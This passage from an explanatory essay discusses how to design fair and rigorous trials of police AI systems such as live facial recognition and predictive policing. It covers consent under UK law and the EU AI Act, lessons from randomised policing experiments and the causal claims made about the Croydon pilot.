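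Berlin comes closest to meeting the conditions, but a commuter in a hurry could still miss the markings there, and people who haven't read a sign haven't agreed to be filmed just because they don't object. The German federal government cited the federal police law as the legal basis for filming other passengers and relied on consent only for the volunteers.

British forces don't rely on individual consent either. The government's surveillance camera code uses the phrase "surveillance by consent" by analogy with the general public support that British policing depends on. A trial can have that kind of support even if some residents would refuse to take part. The Metropolitan Police won a High Court case in April 2026 on a different question. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the claimants accepted that the police had the power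 to use live facial recognition but argued that the policy left officers too much discretion. The force succeeded on both grounds, according to Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*. A lawful policy can justify scanning people who haven't agreed to it, but those people still aren't volunteers.

Signs also give little information about what may happen after a scan. Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when the software matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Someone deciding whether to walk past a camera would want to know this could happen.

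### Article 61 and the exception for police

The EU's AI Act sets a much stricter standard than a sign. Article 61 covers real-world tests of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes. Organisers must obtain freely given, informed consent before anyone takes part. They have to explain:

- the nature and aims of the test, and any inconvenience it may cause
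- the conditions of the test and how long the person's participation will last
- the right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time, without disadvantage or giving a reason
- how to ask for the system's predictions or decisions to be reversed or disregarded
- the test's identification number and whom to contact

The organisers must also date and document the consent and give the person a copy, which they cannot do with a sign on the pavement. Under the Act's original timetable, adopted in 2024, the article was to apply from 2 August 2026.

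Article 60, which sets the general conditions for such tests, contains the exception for law enforcement. Police may test a system without people's consent if asking for it would prevent the test. But neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the organisers must delete their personal data afterwards. The Act's separate, severe restrictions on police use of live facial recognition in public places still apply.

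On a plain reading, the exception would let police run permitted software on a crowd in the background, but not stop or arrest people because of its alerts, so trials like those in London and South Wales would not qualify in the EU today. The Act defines a subject as a person who "participates" in the test, and a police force might argue that the rule therefore doesn't protect passers-by. That argument seems weak if the software turns every face into a template and searches for a match.

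The exception also has limited value for measurement, because officers who can't stop anyone can't verify alerts about strangers. Evaluators still need seeded participants, who can give full consent.

### How can a trial team deal with reactivity?

A trial team can estimate how many people turn away. It might place one counter before the first sign and another beyond the cameras, then compare the difference between the two counts with the difference on ordinary days, when some people also turn back or enter a shop. The counters shouldn't record faces, or the team would be collecting data on people who had refused.

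Such a count can show whether the public avoids the cameras, but it gives almost no information about wanted people. If all ten wanted people in the imaginary street stayed away, the crowd would shrink by only 0.1%, far less than it varies from day to day. The count also misses everyone who read the announcement and never came.

To measure awareness, interviewers could ask a random sample of people who had passed the cameras whether they had seen a sign and what they thought it meant. With 400 answers, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. If only a tenth had noticed the sign, the police would have little basis for claiming that the others had consented.

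Separating deterrence by the sign from deterrence by the software requires more conditions:

| Condition | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Starting point |
| Officers and an unmarked van | Police presence |
| Officers, van and signs, with the cameras off | Notice of facial recognition |
| Officers, van and signs, with the cameras on | Alerts, and the stops that follow them |

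If crime falls equally in the last two conditions, the team has no evidence that the software itself deters anyone. A sign announcing facial recognition would be false while the cameras were off, but the force could truthfully write that cameras "may be in use" if it switched them on only on some days. The comparison would become less clear over time, because news of arrests on camera days could frighten people on the other days too. Each condition would also need many days.

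The best way to measure recognition in a notified crowd is to include participants who have consented to the test. Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the Cambridge researchers recruited people to test the Essex system during a real deployment. The researchers therefore knew whom the system should find, even if every real suspect had stayed away. This method doesn't solve the problem of consent for the rest of the crowd, whose faces the system also scanned, or show how well the software recognises people who try to evade it. To test evasion, a team could pay some of the participants a bonus for each pass without an alert and let them choose their own hats, scarves and routes through the zone. Their TPIR would probably be a better estimate of how often the system recognises determined suspects than the rate for people who simply walk past.

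The police should also consult the public before the trial, while residents can still change it. Residents could influence the location, the detour, how officers treat people who turn away and the number of wrongful stops that would end the trial. The Metropolitan Police put information about its trials online only in July 2018, after the first five deployments. A general opinion poll is a poor substitute for local consultation. More than 1,000 Londoners took part in a survey on police use of the technology, according to the Mayor of London's *Future framework for facial recognition software*. That is an average of about 30 people in each of the 32 boroughs, far too few to represent Stratford or Romford. Consultation also publicises the trial, so the team needs to measure crime and footfall before the consultation begins.

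An ethics committee can check these plans and insist that officers leave alone anyone who turns away. The London Policing Ethics Panel argued in 2018 that trials resembling field research should follow research ethics. Organisers would then need consent or a "compelling justification for dispensing with consent", which generally means that the research serves the interests of each person involved. A committee can reject a trial that lacks such a justification, but its approval doesn't reduce the effect of signs on the results.

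### Should police test in secret?

A covert trial would avoid most of these distortions. Wanted people would have no warning, passers-by would behave normally, and the police could learn how many alerts the cameras would produce in a crowd unaware of them. This might be valuable when the threat is rare and serious.

However, a secret trial gives thousands of people who aren't suspected of anything no chance to refuse. The police can't easily explain the trial to them afterwards, because they don't know who most of them were. In Britain, covert surveillance also falls under stricter legislation than overt cameras. If people discovered the trial, they might distrust later signs and consultations, which would affect future trials.

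The results of a secret trial could also mislead the police. If a force plans to use marked vans and announce its deployments, some wanted people will avoid them. A secret trial might find 20 suspects a day where an announced deployment would find five, and the force needs the lower number to decide whether to buy the system.

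## What have randomised policing experiments taught about trial design?

A trial, open or secret, needs a comparison group to show what the technology adds. Police researchers have used randomisation to create comparison groups since the early 1980s, first to study arrests and later to study body cameras and crime prediction software. Several of these trials ran into problems that could just as easily affect a test of an AI system.

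### A lottery for arrests in Minneapolis

In the early 1980s, Americans disagreed about how the police should handle minor domestic assaults. Sherman and Berk (1984), in *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment*, describe how a lottery decided whether officers arrested the suspect, sent him away for eight hours or gave the couple advice. Each officer carried a pad of colour-coded report forms in random order, and the top form determined the response to the next eligible case. The experiment excluded severe injuries. The researchers followed 314 cases for six months, using police records and interviews with victims:

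| Police response | Repeat violence, police records | Repeat violence, victims' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 19% | 37% |
| Sending the suspect away | 24% | 33% |

Arrest did best on both measures, but the percentages represent few people. In the police records, 10% of the arrest group is between 9 and 14 suspects, depending on whether the group includes everyone assigned to arrest or everyone actually arrested. Only 49% of the victims completed all 12 follow-up interviews.

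Officers could see the next form on the pad before they reached the scene, so an officer who thought the next response unsuitable could leave the case out of the experiment. The researchers had planned to ride along and check, but eligible cases were too rare for this to work. Most officers contributed only one or two cases, while three officers supplied almost 28% of the total.

Officers also did not always follow the random assignment. They arrested 91 of the 92 suspects assigned to arrest, but gave advice in only 78% of the cases assigned to it and sent the suspect away in only 73%. When they didn't follow these two assignments, they usually made an arrest instead, perhaps because the man refused to leave. Of the 136 people they arrested, 45 had been assigned to another response, and these were probably some of the most difficult suspects. A comparison based on what the police did, rather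 than what they were assigned to do, could therefore make arrest look less effective than it was.

The usual solution is an *intention-to-treat analysis*, which compares people by the treatment the lottery assigned them, whether or not they received it. This keeps the groups similar but shrinks the measured effect. In Minneapolis, the police arrested 99% of the suspects assigned to arrest and 20% of the others, a difference of 79 percentage points. If arrest has the same effect on everyone, the measured effect would be about 79% of the true effect. Trials of AI systems face the same problem when some staff assigned the software ignore it and others who weren't assigned it borrow a colleague's login.

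Sherman and Berk warned that it was too early for legislatures to make arrest mandatory. The experiment was too small to show whether arrest made some kinds of suspect more violent, and Minneapolis was unusual in keeping most arrested suspects in jail overnight. The frequent interviews might also have deterred suspects, which would be another case of reactivity. But they recommended arrest in most cases, and policy soon changed. In March 1984, Minneapolis began to require a written explanation from officers who did not make an arrest when they legally could. Many states went further and made arrest mandatory.

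Some scholars thought the publicity had come too soon. Richard Lempert admired the experiment but suggested that it should not have been publicised. In *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy* (1989), Sherman and Ellen Cohn reply that critics of other well-known police studies had not asked for those studies to go unpublicised. Withholding a relevant result from the police would have been hard to justify, but lawmakers could have made the new rules temporary until other cities had repeated the experiment.

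### Five repeats and a 23-year follow-up

The US Justice Department's research agency paid to repeat the Minneapolis experiment in Charlotte, Colorado Springs, Dade County, Milwaukee and Omaha, at about $750,000 each. Officers now had to report that a case was eligible before they learned which response to use. In Milwaukee, the officer telephoned the researchers and stayed on the line while they opened a sealed envelope. Across the five cities, officers departed from the assigned response in less than 7% of cases, compared with 18% in Minneapolis.

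The results seemed contradictory because, in an early review of all six experiments, suspects assigned to arrest reoffended more in three cities and less in the other three. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan (2001) then combined 4,032 cases from the five repeats in a study published by the National Institute of Justice. Victims reported reoffending by about 36% of suspects in the arrest group and 48% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Police records showed reductions of only 4% to 10%, depending on the measure, and none was significant. The effect of arrest did not differ significantly between cities.

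As with the two studies of the Essex software, different results don't necessarily mean different effects. The Omaha experiment contributed 100 suspects assigned to arrest and 196 others. If the true rates there were 36% and 48%, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about six percentage points. Even if every victim had been interviewed, the difference would have been statistically significant only about half the time.

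To combine the cities' results, the researchers had to account for each suspect's city and criminal record. Milwaukee assigned 68% of its suspects to arrest and Colorado Springs only 26%, while 62% of Milwaukee's suspects had been arrested before, against 43% in Colorado Springs. Without an adjustment, the combined arrest group would have contained more people with criminal records than the other group. The researchers also chose five outcome measures from more than 300 possibilities. They could do this because the agency had required every city to collect comparable data. Police forces testing the same AI product could also agree to collect comparable data.

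A much later study of the Milwaukee experiment raised a more serious doubt about arrest. *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects* (Sherman and Harris, 2014) reports how many of the 1,125 victims had died after 23 years. Of the victims whose partners had been assigned to arrest, 9.3% had died, compared with 5.7% of those whose partners had been assigned to a warning. The death rate was 64% higher in the arrest group (95% confidence interval 2% to 163%). Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, and most were from heart disease and other illnesses.

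This result is troubling but not secure. In the arrest group, 48% of suspects had jobs, compared with 35% in the warning group. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, so there may have been a problem with the assignment or the records. Adjusting for this gap and two other differences made the estimated effect larger, but adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

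In the most striking subgroup result, 14 of 125 Black victims with jobs died after an assigned arrest, compared with none of 67 after an assigned warning (*p* = 0.003). Sherman and Harris made 22 such comparisons, and multiplying the *p*-value by 22 to correct for this gives 0.066, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The main result still shows why a trial team should keep the assignment list for as long as the law allows, because six months of data on repeat violence could not have revealed a difference in deaths that emerged over decades.

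### Body cameras in Rialto and Washington

In 2012, the police in Rialto, a Californian city of 100,000 people, began testing whether officers use less force when they wear video cameras. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, report that all 54 front-line officers took part. Over a year, a lottery assigned cameras to 489 shifts and no cameras to 499. Officers recorded eight uses of force during the camera shifts and 17 during the others.

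Force was about twice as common without cameras (17 incidents to eight), but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, or no effect. If cameras made no difference, each of the 25 incidents would be about equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. A second analysis of the same incidents found a statistically significant effect, so a protocol should say which analysis is the main one.

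The researchers assigned shifts because two groups of 27 officers could have revealed only a very large effect. With 988 shifts, the trial seemed much bigger. But most shifts involve no force at all, so the precision depends mainly on the number of incidents. Suppose that both groups have equally many shifts and that the rate of force with cameras is *r* times the rate without. The camera shifts should then account for a share *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*) of all incidents, which is one-half if cameras have no effect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the trial needs roughly this many incidents:

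$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(0.5-p)^2}$$

| True reduction in force | Share of incidents in camera shifts | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | about 70 |
| 30% | 41% | about 250 |
| 20% | 44% | about 630 |
| 10% | 47% | about 2,800 |

Rialto had recorded between 65 and 70 incidents in each of the previous three years. Even at that rate, one year would barely have been enough to detect a halving in incidents. The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, so the trial would need more of them if a few officers used force often.

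Washington DC ran a much larger trial. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe a lottery that assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers. They published their analysis plan before they obtained the outcome data, and two teams of statisticians analysed the results independently. Officers mostly followed the assignment. Those assigned cameras uploaded an average of 665 videos a year, while the others uploaded only 14, presumably from borrowed or wrongly issued cameras.

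The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87 and a 95% confidence interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. In Rialto, the difference between the two kinds of shift works out at about 320 fewer incidents per 1,000 officers per year. Washington's result rules out a drop that large there, although the two police forces may define force differently and use it at different rates. Complaints didn't change detectably either. This null result is informative because it excludes the large benefits many people had hoped for.

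Both trials measured force using officers' own reports. If cameras make officers report incidents they would previously have left out, the extra reports could hide a real fall in the use of force. Yokum and colleagues think it unlikely that cameras greatly reduced unreported force while barely affecting reported force. Still, the equipment under test can influence the records that evaluators use to judge it. This problem could be worse with AI software that writes police reports or searches body camera footage for misconduct. Evaluators would need another measure that works the same way in both groups, such as interviews with a random sample of the people officers dealt with.

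### When the comparison group changes too

In Rialto, the same officers worked some shifts with cameras and others without. If they became more patient while wearing cameras, they might have stayed patient on shifts without them. Researchers call this *contamination*, because the comparison group receives part of the treatment. Suppose that cameras would prevent 60 of every 100 incidents and that half of this effect carries over to shifts without cameras. There would then be 40 incidents with cameras and 70 without, so the measured reduction would be 30 instead of 60.

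Ariel and colleagues believe that something like this happened. Total uses of force fell from 67 in the year before the trial to 25 during it. At the earlier rate, the shifts without cameras would have had about 34 incidents, but they had 17. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could other changes in Rialto that year. The police chief co-wrote the paper and managed the trial personally, and officers who knew he was interested may have behaved more carefully or reported less force.

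Ariel et al., in *Contagious Accountability*, combined Rialto with six other sites in Britain and the United States and found an even larger drop in complaints. They fell by 93%, from 1,539 in the year before the trials to an annual rate of 113. But the difference between shifts with cameras (27 complaints) and shifts without them (30) was not significant. Ariel et al. argue that accountability spread from the shifts with cameras to those without.

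The lottery does not support that argument, because there was no difference between the two kinds of shift. The argument relies on a before-and-after comparison, which a randomised trial is meant to improve on. At one site, complaints fell from about three per officer per year to one for every five officers. Before attributing such a steep fall to cameras, one would want to know whether both totals covered the same officers, shifts and types of complaint. A group of officers who never wore cameras would have helped separate contamination from other changes.

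The Washington trial assigned body cameras to individual officers, so no officer was supposed to alternate between working with and without one. But officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so some contamination was still possible. Yokum and colleagues therefore checked whether use of force and complaints had fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived. They hadn't, so contamination is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit.

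A trial team usually has to balance contamination against sample size when it decides what the lottery should assign:

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | Many units, even in a small police force | Officers carry habits from one shift to the next |
| Officers | Less carry-over | Both groups attend some of the same calls |
| Districts | Little mixing | Very few units |

### Predicting crime in Shreveport

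In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested a statistical model that predicted which 400-foot squares were likely to have a property crime within the next month. They randomly assigned three districts to send overtime patrols to the predicted squares and three to send them to places where crimes had recently clustered. The research organisation RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the prediction districts (*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*, 2014).

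Six districts are too few for this kind of trial. The lottery selected two of four high-crime districts and one of two districts with less crime. There are six ways to make the first choice and two ways to make the second, so the lottery had only 12 possible results. The selected districts would do better than every other possible combination by chance one time in 12, or about 8%, so a test based only on the lottery could never reach the usual 5% level. Analysing each month separately gives more data points but doesn't solve this problem, because months in one district share the same streets and commanders and so aren't independent.

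The prediction districts also used their maps very differently. Two, under one command, used cars with two officers who ignored routine calls and looked for people with serious criminal records. The third used single officers who also answered calls and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Monthly meetings were supposed to keep the strategy uniform but never took place. Overtime in the three districts dropped from 1,144 hours in August to 410 in September, which the commanders blamed on illness, holidays and a lack of volunteers.

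RAND reports that property crime in the first two districts fell by 35% relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, when effort was relatively high. The result was statistically significant, but it covers only selected districts and months. The fourth month was September, when overtime had already dropped by almost two-thirds, so the period doesn't fit the description of high effort very well. The reduction may be real, but Shreveport would have needed a new trial to confirm it.

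Even if the police had carried out the trial exactly as planned, it might not have found a difference. Officers said the predicted squares hardly changed from month to month and that they already knew where the trouble spots were. If both groups patrol much the same streets, the trial can't show much about the software. Before starting, the police could have counted how many predicted squares also appeared on an ordinary crime map. RAND recommends that future trials use the same patrols and the same effort in both groups, so that only the source of the map differs.

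### Other trials of prediction and AI software

In Los Angeles, George Mohler and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned each day to patrols of areas chosen either by an algorithm or by a crime analyst. Randomising days gave them many more units than Shreveport's six districts and let them test both methods in the same neighbourhoods. They reported that patrols based on the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols based on the analyst's choices had no significant effect.

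The 7.4% estimate comes from the relationship between crime and the time officers spent in the chosen areas. The lottery did not control that time, and officers probably had less to spare on busy days, so the estimate is less reliable than a direct comparison of the two sets of days. Some of the researchers, including Mohler, also had a financial interest in PredPol, the company that sold the software, so an independent repeat would be especially valuable.

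Philadelphia's police later tested predictions in 20 districts. Some districts sent marked cars to the predicted areas, some sent unmarked cars, some only told officers where the areas were, and some policed as normal. Property crime in the predicted areas was 31% lower with marked cars, but the difference was not statistically significant. The areas were only about 500 feet across, so few crimes could occur in them during a shift. By the calculation for Rialto, the researchers would have needed about 250 crimes inside the areas to detect a 30% reduction reliably. Larger areas would have contained more crimes, but each patrol car would have covered a smaller part of them.

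Chicago's police tried using predictions about people instead of places. In a 2013 pilot, they listed the people at highest risk of gun violence and referred them to local commanders for preventive work. There was no lottery, so *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who weren't on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one. Officers may have used the list to look for suspects, or the listed people may have differed from the others in ways the data didn't capture. If commanders had time for only some of the people at high risk, a lottery could have decided whom they contacted first.

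Trials of office software can avoid the shortage of events, because police officers write reports every day. Ian Adams and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised trial of software that drafts reports from body camera audio, with 85 officers and 755 reports. The software did not significantly shorten the time officers spent on reports, although saving time is one of the main reasons to buy it. The result applies to one version in one medium-sized department, and newer software may do better. The reports also weren't independent, since each officer wrote several. A trial of this kind should also measure accuracy, because an invented detail could harm a defendant.

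### Is it fair to experiment on the public?

In Milwaukee, police arrested some men and not others by random assignment, without the consent of the men or the victims. People may reasonably object that the law should treat similar cases alike. The city council had voted to allow the experiment, and an ethics board had approved it. The police already used both responses, and nobody knew which protected victims better. The experiment also excluded cases of serious injury. In Minneapolis, officers could ignore the random assignment if a suspect attacked them or a victim kept demanding an arrest.

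Suspects had not been treated equally before these experiments either. Sherman and Berk cite observations from 1966 in Boston, Washington and Chicago, where the police made arrests in only 17% of violent misdemeanours. Whether a suspect went to jail probably depended partly on which officer came. A lottery between two lawful responses makes this variation visible and lets researchers learn from it. The lottery would be much harder to defend if there were already good evidence that one response was safer.

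The case for a lottery is simpler when equipment is scarce. Washington's police could not issue all their cameras at once, and the roll-out took 11 months. A lottery was at least as fair as giving the cameras to the commanders who asked first. Yokum and colleagues report that the lottery added little cost, because the police were distributing the cameras anyway and already kept the records needed to measure the results.

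This argument works less well for surveillance. Many residents wanted officers to wear cameras, so the lottery distributed something they saw as a benefit. Facial recognition or a list of likely gunmen also burdens the people it scans or names, and choosing them by lot doesn't make that lawful or justified. An ethics review should therefore consider everyone the system affects. In Washington, Yale University's ethics board classified the trial as "not human subjects research" because the police carried out all the study activities. Under such a rule, a police force could test a much more intrusive system without any university board considering passers-by.

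Supporters of trials also argue that introducing an untested policy is itself an experiment, only without a comparison group. Mandatory arrest laws affected far more families than the Milwaukee trial did. If arrest shortens victims' lives, those laws did much more damage, and perhaps nobody would have noticed the risk without the trial. This is a strong reply to an official who plans to introduce a system everywhere without testing it, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the police shouldn't use the system at all, because that person's alternative to a trial is to leave things as they are.

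The practical objections are stronger when a trial depends on extra work by busy officers. The Minneapolis trial took almost 17 months to collect its 314 cases, and Shreveport ran short of volunteers within four months. A police force can reduce the burden by building the lottery into the normal rota and using records it already keeps. Some difficulties, though, come from the programme itself and would arise even without a trial. Shreveport's analysts had to produce the prediction maps by hand, and RAND judged that they could not have kept this up for much longer than six months.

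## How can a trial show that the AI system caused the outcome?

Police forces rarely use random assignment when they test facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police did not use it in its pilot in Croydon, south London, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026 with cameras fixed to lampposts at the two ends of the high street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 24 operations and 173 arrests. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and there was one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and violence against women and girls was 21% lower.

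The pilot is good evidence that false alerts are rare and that officers can act on correct ones. It is much less clear whether the cameras reduced crime, although many accounts treat this as settled. In January, the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* said the pilot had "helped drive down crime" by 12% in Fairfield ward. After the final results, IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London* reported that the technology "led to" the 10.5% reduction, and a commentator in The Spectator Australia thought the fall probably showed the cameras' deterrent effect. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) was more careful. It said the pilot "coincided with" the fall and noted that the force had given no evidence directly linking the cameras to the drop in violence against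 women and girls.

### What else could have lowered crime in Croydon?

Comparing the same months in two years removes the effect of the seasons, but not of anything else that changed between those years. If crime in similar town centres fell by 8% over the same period, only about 2.7% of Croydon's fall would be left to explain.

Facial recognition was also in use during the baseline period. It led to 249 arrests in Croydon between the start of 2024 and January 2026, of which only a little over 100 came from the pilot. Officers working with camera vans made the rest, most of them presumably before the pilot began. The 10.5% figure may therefore partly reflect a comparison between fixed cameras and vans.

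The force chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot and because earlier deployments there had gone well. Places with unusually high crime in one year tend to have less in the next even if nobody does anything, because part of the high figure was bad luck, an effect called regression to the mean. The effect may be small in Croydon, whose problems have lasted for years, but the force would need several years of figures to show that.

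The size of the reported effect also depends on the period and category chosen. The reported fall was 12% after three months and 10.5% after six. If both figures cover the same area and crime was spread evenly over the baseline, crime fell by about 9% in the second three months. The 21% fall in violence against women and girls was the largest in any category, and the largest of several noisy figures is usually an overestimate. The force published these percentages without the numbers of crimes, so readers can't calculate how much of each fall could be due to chance.

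Extra police officers are another possible cause, because specialist officers and neighbourhood teams were on the street throughout each operation. *Panic on the Streets of London* (Draca, Machin and Witt, 2008) studied the weeks after the bombings of July 2005, when police deployment in central London rose by more than 30%. Crime there fell significantly compared with outer London, without facial recognition.

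In Croydon, though, the cameras and extra officers were present only briefly. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 101 hours, or just over four hours per operation. The cameras were therefore on for about 2.3% of the 4,368 hours in six months. Suppose those hours were busy and would normally have had 5% of the area's crime. Even if the operations had prevented every offence while they lasted, total crime would have fallen by only 5%.

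Most of a 10.5% reduction would therefore have to come from the hours when the cameras were off. This is possible, because custody may have kept some of the people arrested from shoplifting, and others may have avoided the high street because they couldn't tell when the cameras were running. But if the area normally had 3,000 crimes in six months (an invented figure), a 10.5% fall would mean 315 fewer crimes, or nearly two for every arrest. That is a lot to expect when 39% of the offences linked to the arrests had taken place outside Croydon. But the arrests may also have prevented crimes elsewhere, which Croydon's figures would not show.

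The force said in January that an evaluation would follow "in the coming months" and that it had no plans to extend the pilot. The May results came without a full evaluation. In June, the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cited the same figures, again without a comparison area, to support fixed cameras in the West End and Soho. Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026), published on 4 November, said that expansion was expected in December and did not mention an evaluation.

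### Would the police have caught them anyway?

It is easier to credit the cameras with the 173 arrests than with the fall in crime, because an alert came before each arrest. But the cameras added fewer than 173 arrests, since officers would have found some of those people by other means. One woman who was arrested had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years, so ordinary methods would probably not have found her that winter. Another arrest was of a man wanted for a rape in Croydon in November, during the pilot. Detectives would have been looking for him anyway, so the cameras may only have led to an earlier arrest, though that can still be valuable in such a case.

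A further 37 arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions, such as those on registered sex offenders. Officers might never have discovered some of these breaches without a stop. Discovering a breach can add to recorded crime, so a force that measures its success by all recorded offences may look less successful because it detected more of them.

"One arrest every 35 minutes" is based on how long the cameras ran, not how long officers worked. If 15 officers attended each operation, the pilot used about 1,500 officer-hours, or nearly nine per arrest, excluding work on watchlists. The force says that facial recognition finds wanted people much faster than door-to-door enquiries, but gives no figures for the enquiries. It also says that the average time to locate a wanted person fell by more than half compared with van deployments. That comparison suits the pilot's original purpose of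 finding out whether officers could work more efficiently without a van.

A trial could measure the added arrests directly by choosing at random which wanted people go on the watchlist. Suppose a police force has 2,000 wanted people on file, none of them for the most serious offences. It puts a random 1,000 of them on the watchlist and continues its ordinary enquiries for all 2,000. Three months later, it has arrested 300 people from the watchlist group, 150 of them after an alert, and 240 from the other group. The cameras have therefore added about 60 arrests. The force could truthfully report 150 arrests after alerts, but about 90 of those people would have been arrested within the three months anyway.

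### Comparing places with and without the system

The simplest improvement on Croydon's before-and-after figure is to measure the same change somewhere else. Researchers call this a *difference-in-differences* design. For counts of crimes, the estimated effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{after}/\text{before, with the system}}{\text{after}/\text{before, without it}} - 1$$

Suppose incidents rise from 100 to 105 in shops with cameras and from 100 to 125 in shops without them. The estimated effect of the cameras is 1.05/1.25 − 1, a 16% reduction. A before-and-after comparison of only the shops with cameras would have suggested that the cameras increased incidents by 5%. The 16% estimate assumes that incidents would have changed by the same proportion in both groups without the cameras.

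Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket cooperative, used control stores in this way when it tried live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets for six months in 2024. The system searched for people the stores had recorded for serious harmful behaviour, such as assaulting or threatening staff. An independent evaluation estimated that the system reduced such behaviour by 16%.

That estimate is much stronger evidence than Croydon's 10.5%, because a national rise or fall in retail crime would have affected the control stores too. The two groups could still differ in more than the software, for example if managers who are keen on cameras also hire more guards. Shop staff record the incidents, and they may report more carefully during a trial, or less carefully if they believe the cameras have solved the problem. An evaluator can check for changes in reporting by comparing staff reports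 with a random sample of video from both groups of stores.

New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, published the findings of his inquiry into the trial in June 2025. The system had scanned faces almost 226 million times, counting repeat visits, and issued 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the alerts. Webster concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high because the cameras scanned every visitor, but found that safeguards such as the rapid deletion of almost all images had reduced it to an acceptable level. He wanted improvements before any permanent or wider use, and was concerned about the system's accuracy for Māori and Pacific people. The estimated benefit was part of the case for the system, because it is hard to call an intrusion proportionate without knowing what it achieves.

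The choice of control places also matters. Nottingham Trent University evaluated police foot patrols in 25 small areas of Leicestershire, using three years of crime data from before the patrols and one year from during them. Its researchers used a *synthetic control* method to find the most similar areas without patrols. This method looks for untreated places, or a weighted mixture of them, where crime rose and fell with crime in the treated place for years beforehand. If crime in the two diverges when the patrols begin, the patrols are a plausible cause. The researchers also questioned 1,901 people on the street in ten patrolled and ten control areas, which can reveal effects that police records miss. Someone could still apply the method to Croydon, because the police hold years of crime data for every London town centre.

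A fall in crime in one place might only mean that offenders have moved elsewhere. This is called *displacement*, and it is hard to rule out. *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023*, an evaluation of government-funded patrols, describes an 11% fall in violence and robbery in one set of hot spots the year before, with no sign that crime had moved into a 50-metre strip around them. But offenders could have moved further than that. Small shifts are also hard to detect. If ten crimes move from a town centre into surrounding streets that normally have 200, crime in those streets rises by only 5%, and chance alone often produces a change of that size.

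In the year ending March 2023, the same evaluation found no significant effect on the number of crimes in the hot spots. The programme may have worked less well that year, or the earlier result may have been partly luck. Either way, a force that had evaluated only the first year would have been too confident in the programme, and Croydon's figures cover only half a year.

### No noticeable effect in Essex

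Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against live facial recognition, says Bland and Verrey's report on the Essex system found no noticeable effect on crime. Essex Police, which commissioned the research and lists the report as *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*, has not publicised a different result. Its summary of the research discusses accuracy and bias at length but leaves out crime.

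Such a result means little without a confidence interval, as with the comparisons of recognition rates between groups. Essex's police force had carried out 77 deployments by late August 2025, according to Biometric Update. If a town centre normally has ten crimes a day, 77 deployment days would have about 770. Even with a very large number of ordinary days for comparison, the estimate would have a standard error of about 3.6% from chance alone. By this rough calculation, the true reduction would have to be about 10% for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of fewer deployments, or of towns with less crime, could detect only larger effects.

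The result also doesn't show that the cameras failed in Croydon. Officers there made about seven arrests per operation and kept returning to one high street, whereas the 16 deployments listed on the Essex website led to 44 arrests, fewer than three per deployment. Repeated operations in one place may deter people more than occasional visits. If so, the force should be able to show it with a trial designed to test it.

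### A trial with dates drawn by lot

Such a trial needs to separate the software from the officers who accompany it. It could use 12 town centres, sorted into six pairs with similar size, crime levels and opening hours, and run as follows:

1. The police choose the dates in advance. For each date, a coin toss decides which town in each pair has its cameras on.
2. The other town gets the same number of officers for the same hours, with the same equipment and signs, but with the cameras off.
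3. Analysts count the thefts, robberies and assaults that the public report in the town centre between the start of the operation and midnight. They leave out offences that officers discover through an alert.
4. They count the same offences in a ring of surrounding streets, and in both areas over the following week.
5. They complete the main analysis before anyone tells them which town had its cameras on.

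The protocol fixes the boundaries on a map, the list of offences and the method of analysis before the first coin toss. Because both towns in a pair have operations on the same day, a wet Saturday or a national campaign against shoplifting affects both. Officers will know whether the cameras are on, so the force should also record where they go and how many people they stop.

The number of dates needed depends on how small an effect the police want to detect. By the calculation used for Rialto, detecting a 10% fall requires about 2,800 crimes in total, so the police would need enough dates to expect about 1,500 crimes in each arm of the trial if the cameras had no effect. To detect a 5% fall, they would need about 6,100 in each arm.

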